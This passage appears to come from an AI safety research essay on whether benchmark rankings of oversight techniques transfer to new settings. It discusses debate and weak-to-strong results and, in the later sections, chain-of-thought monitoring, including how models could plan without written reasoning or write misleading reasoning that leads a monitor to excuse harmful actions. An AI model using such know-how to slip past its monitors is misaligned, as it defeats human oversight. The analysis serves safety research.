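A consistent ranking across benchmark families also shows only that the ranking holds across the differences between those families. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, but every task used a rule that made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. The result no longer held when that rule changed. Nine more tasks with the same rule would have made the ranking look more reliable, but would not have tested whether it depended on the rule.

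People can test any selection rule by hiding one benchmark family, choosing based on results from the others, and measuring the loss on the hidden one. In Yuan and colleagues' table, choosing by a single family and applying the choice to another loses 15.4 points on average over the six possible cases. Choosing by average rank over two families and applying the choice to the third loses 2.3. Almost all of the difference comes from avoiding that one TD3BC combination, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, but using a second family did prevent a very bad choice that one family alone had allowed.

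Some oversight research now tests methods on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop them. In a study of automated research, Anthropic (2026) had agents improve a model's scores on safety benchmarks, rejected methods that significantly damaged its general abilities, and then tested the best method on a benchmark the agents had not used. A method that fails this test probably isn't worth pursuing. Passing is weaker evidence that a method will work in an untested setting, because researchers could still build and score the hidden benchmark.

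### The case against extrapolating

All of these calculations treat the new setting as one more draw from the same population as the benchmarks. Laplace's rule of succession relies on the same assumption. If one technique has beaten another in all n families tested, and every underlying win rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that it wins in the next family is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 80% after three families and 91% after nine. These figures apply only if the next family is no more unusual than the earlier ones.

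Researchers choose benchmark tasks that are short, cheap and easy to score, and settings such as the oversight of models that outperform people often go untested because they have none of these properties. Burns and colleagues describe two differences between their experiments and this setting that could make their results too optimistic. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, and so may learn to copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied the mistakes of a small model. GPT-4 had also probably seen human answers to questions like those in the tests, whereas a model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out because no one has written it down.

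Either difference could change the order of techniques as well as their scores. The confidence loss reinforces the student's confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. This helps when those predictions tend to be correct. If the student is instead most confident about which labels the supervisor would give, the loss would reinforce the supervisor's errors and could rank below a technique that improves the labels.

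A second problem is that people may never find out how well a technique worked. Burns and colleagues used true labels to stop training at the best moment, which on language tasks recovered about 15 points more of the gap than training to the end. They call this cheating because it can't be done without the labels. Measuring selection loss, comparing a critic with a judge, and picking the best of a shortlist also require true labels.

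The usual approach is to split a hard task into easier parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that existing techniques depend on a person being able to judge each part clearly and correctly. Its example is deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different model is scheming, which experts may disagree about. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows whether they are for this kind of research.

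### When the model changes

Even an oversight technique tested in the right setting can stop working on the next model. The best-documented case is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. This ranking depends on models doing their important reasoning in writing.

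*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that monitorability might be a temporary result of how developers train models. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) have since studied how training affects it at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They tracked models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains.

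The first ability improved as base models got better at predicting text, and changes in architecture also helped. The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. The second ability can grow with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

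A model that can plan silently threatens the ranking less than one that can also write convincing but misleading reasoning. Suppose that a monitor that sees only actions catches 40% of harmful attempts, and one that also reads the model's reasoning catches 90% of the attempts planned in writing and 40% of the rest. If models write out half of their plans, the second monitor catches 65%. If they write out none, both monitors catch 40%. The second monitor would fall behind the first only if the written reasoning misled it into excusing actions it would otherwise have flagged, which requires the model to control what it writes.

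No study here reports such a reversal, but the properties the technique relies on are fairly clearly weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with more unwritten reasoning. Lower perplexity is one of developers' main aims in training a base model, so this pressure won't go away by itself.

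Extrapolating the trend is risky too. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and that this control fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Eight months later, Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. Both results may hold, because the models and the training may have differed. But anyone who had read only the first report would have expected further training to make models easier to monitor.

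### Choosing anyway

Somebody has to choose a technique, and refusing to use the benchmarks means choosing on some other basis, such as familiarity, price or how persuasive the theory sounds. Under the selection model, the top technique on the benchmarks is a better bet than a random one if r, the correlation between performance on the benchmarks and in the new setting, is positive. The exact value of r doesn't have to be known. The expected gain is proportional to r, so it depends only on the average of what one believes about r. Someone who gives an 80% chance to r = 0.3 and a 20% chance to r = −0.3 has an average of 0.18 and an expected gain of 0.28 standard deviations.

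This argument works only if the direction of the correlation is known, at least on balance. A negative correlation makes the benchmark's winner worse than a random pick, and such correlations have appeared for Li's training algorithms at two model sizes and for Malik and colleagues' unspoiled reward models. So it helps to consider what could reverse a ranking before using it. For instance, a benchmark that scores techniques by how often the judge agrees with the strong model would favour techniques that make judges gullible, and the damage would grow as the models became more persuasive.

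How a technique fails also matters, as well as its expected gain. A technique that does slightly worse on average but fails in ways people notice may well be a better choice than one that does slightly better but fails silently, and rank correlations don't measure this difference. People can often combine techniques, too. For example, they can both read the reasoning and check the actions, so that each provides some protection if the other stops working. They then need the ranking only to decide where to put most of the effort.

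Sometimes a developer doesn't have to choose a technique yet. A developer who can't tell which one will work in a new setting can give the model less freedom there, limit it to tasks that people can check, or spend another month testing a shortlist. Delay has drawbacks, but the less benchmark results correlate with results in the new setting, the more useful that month of testing is.
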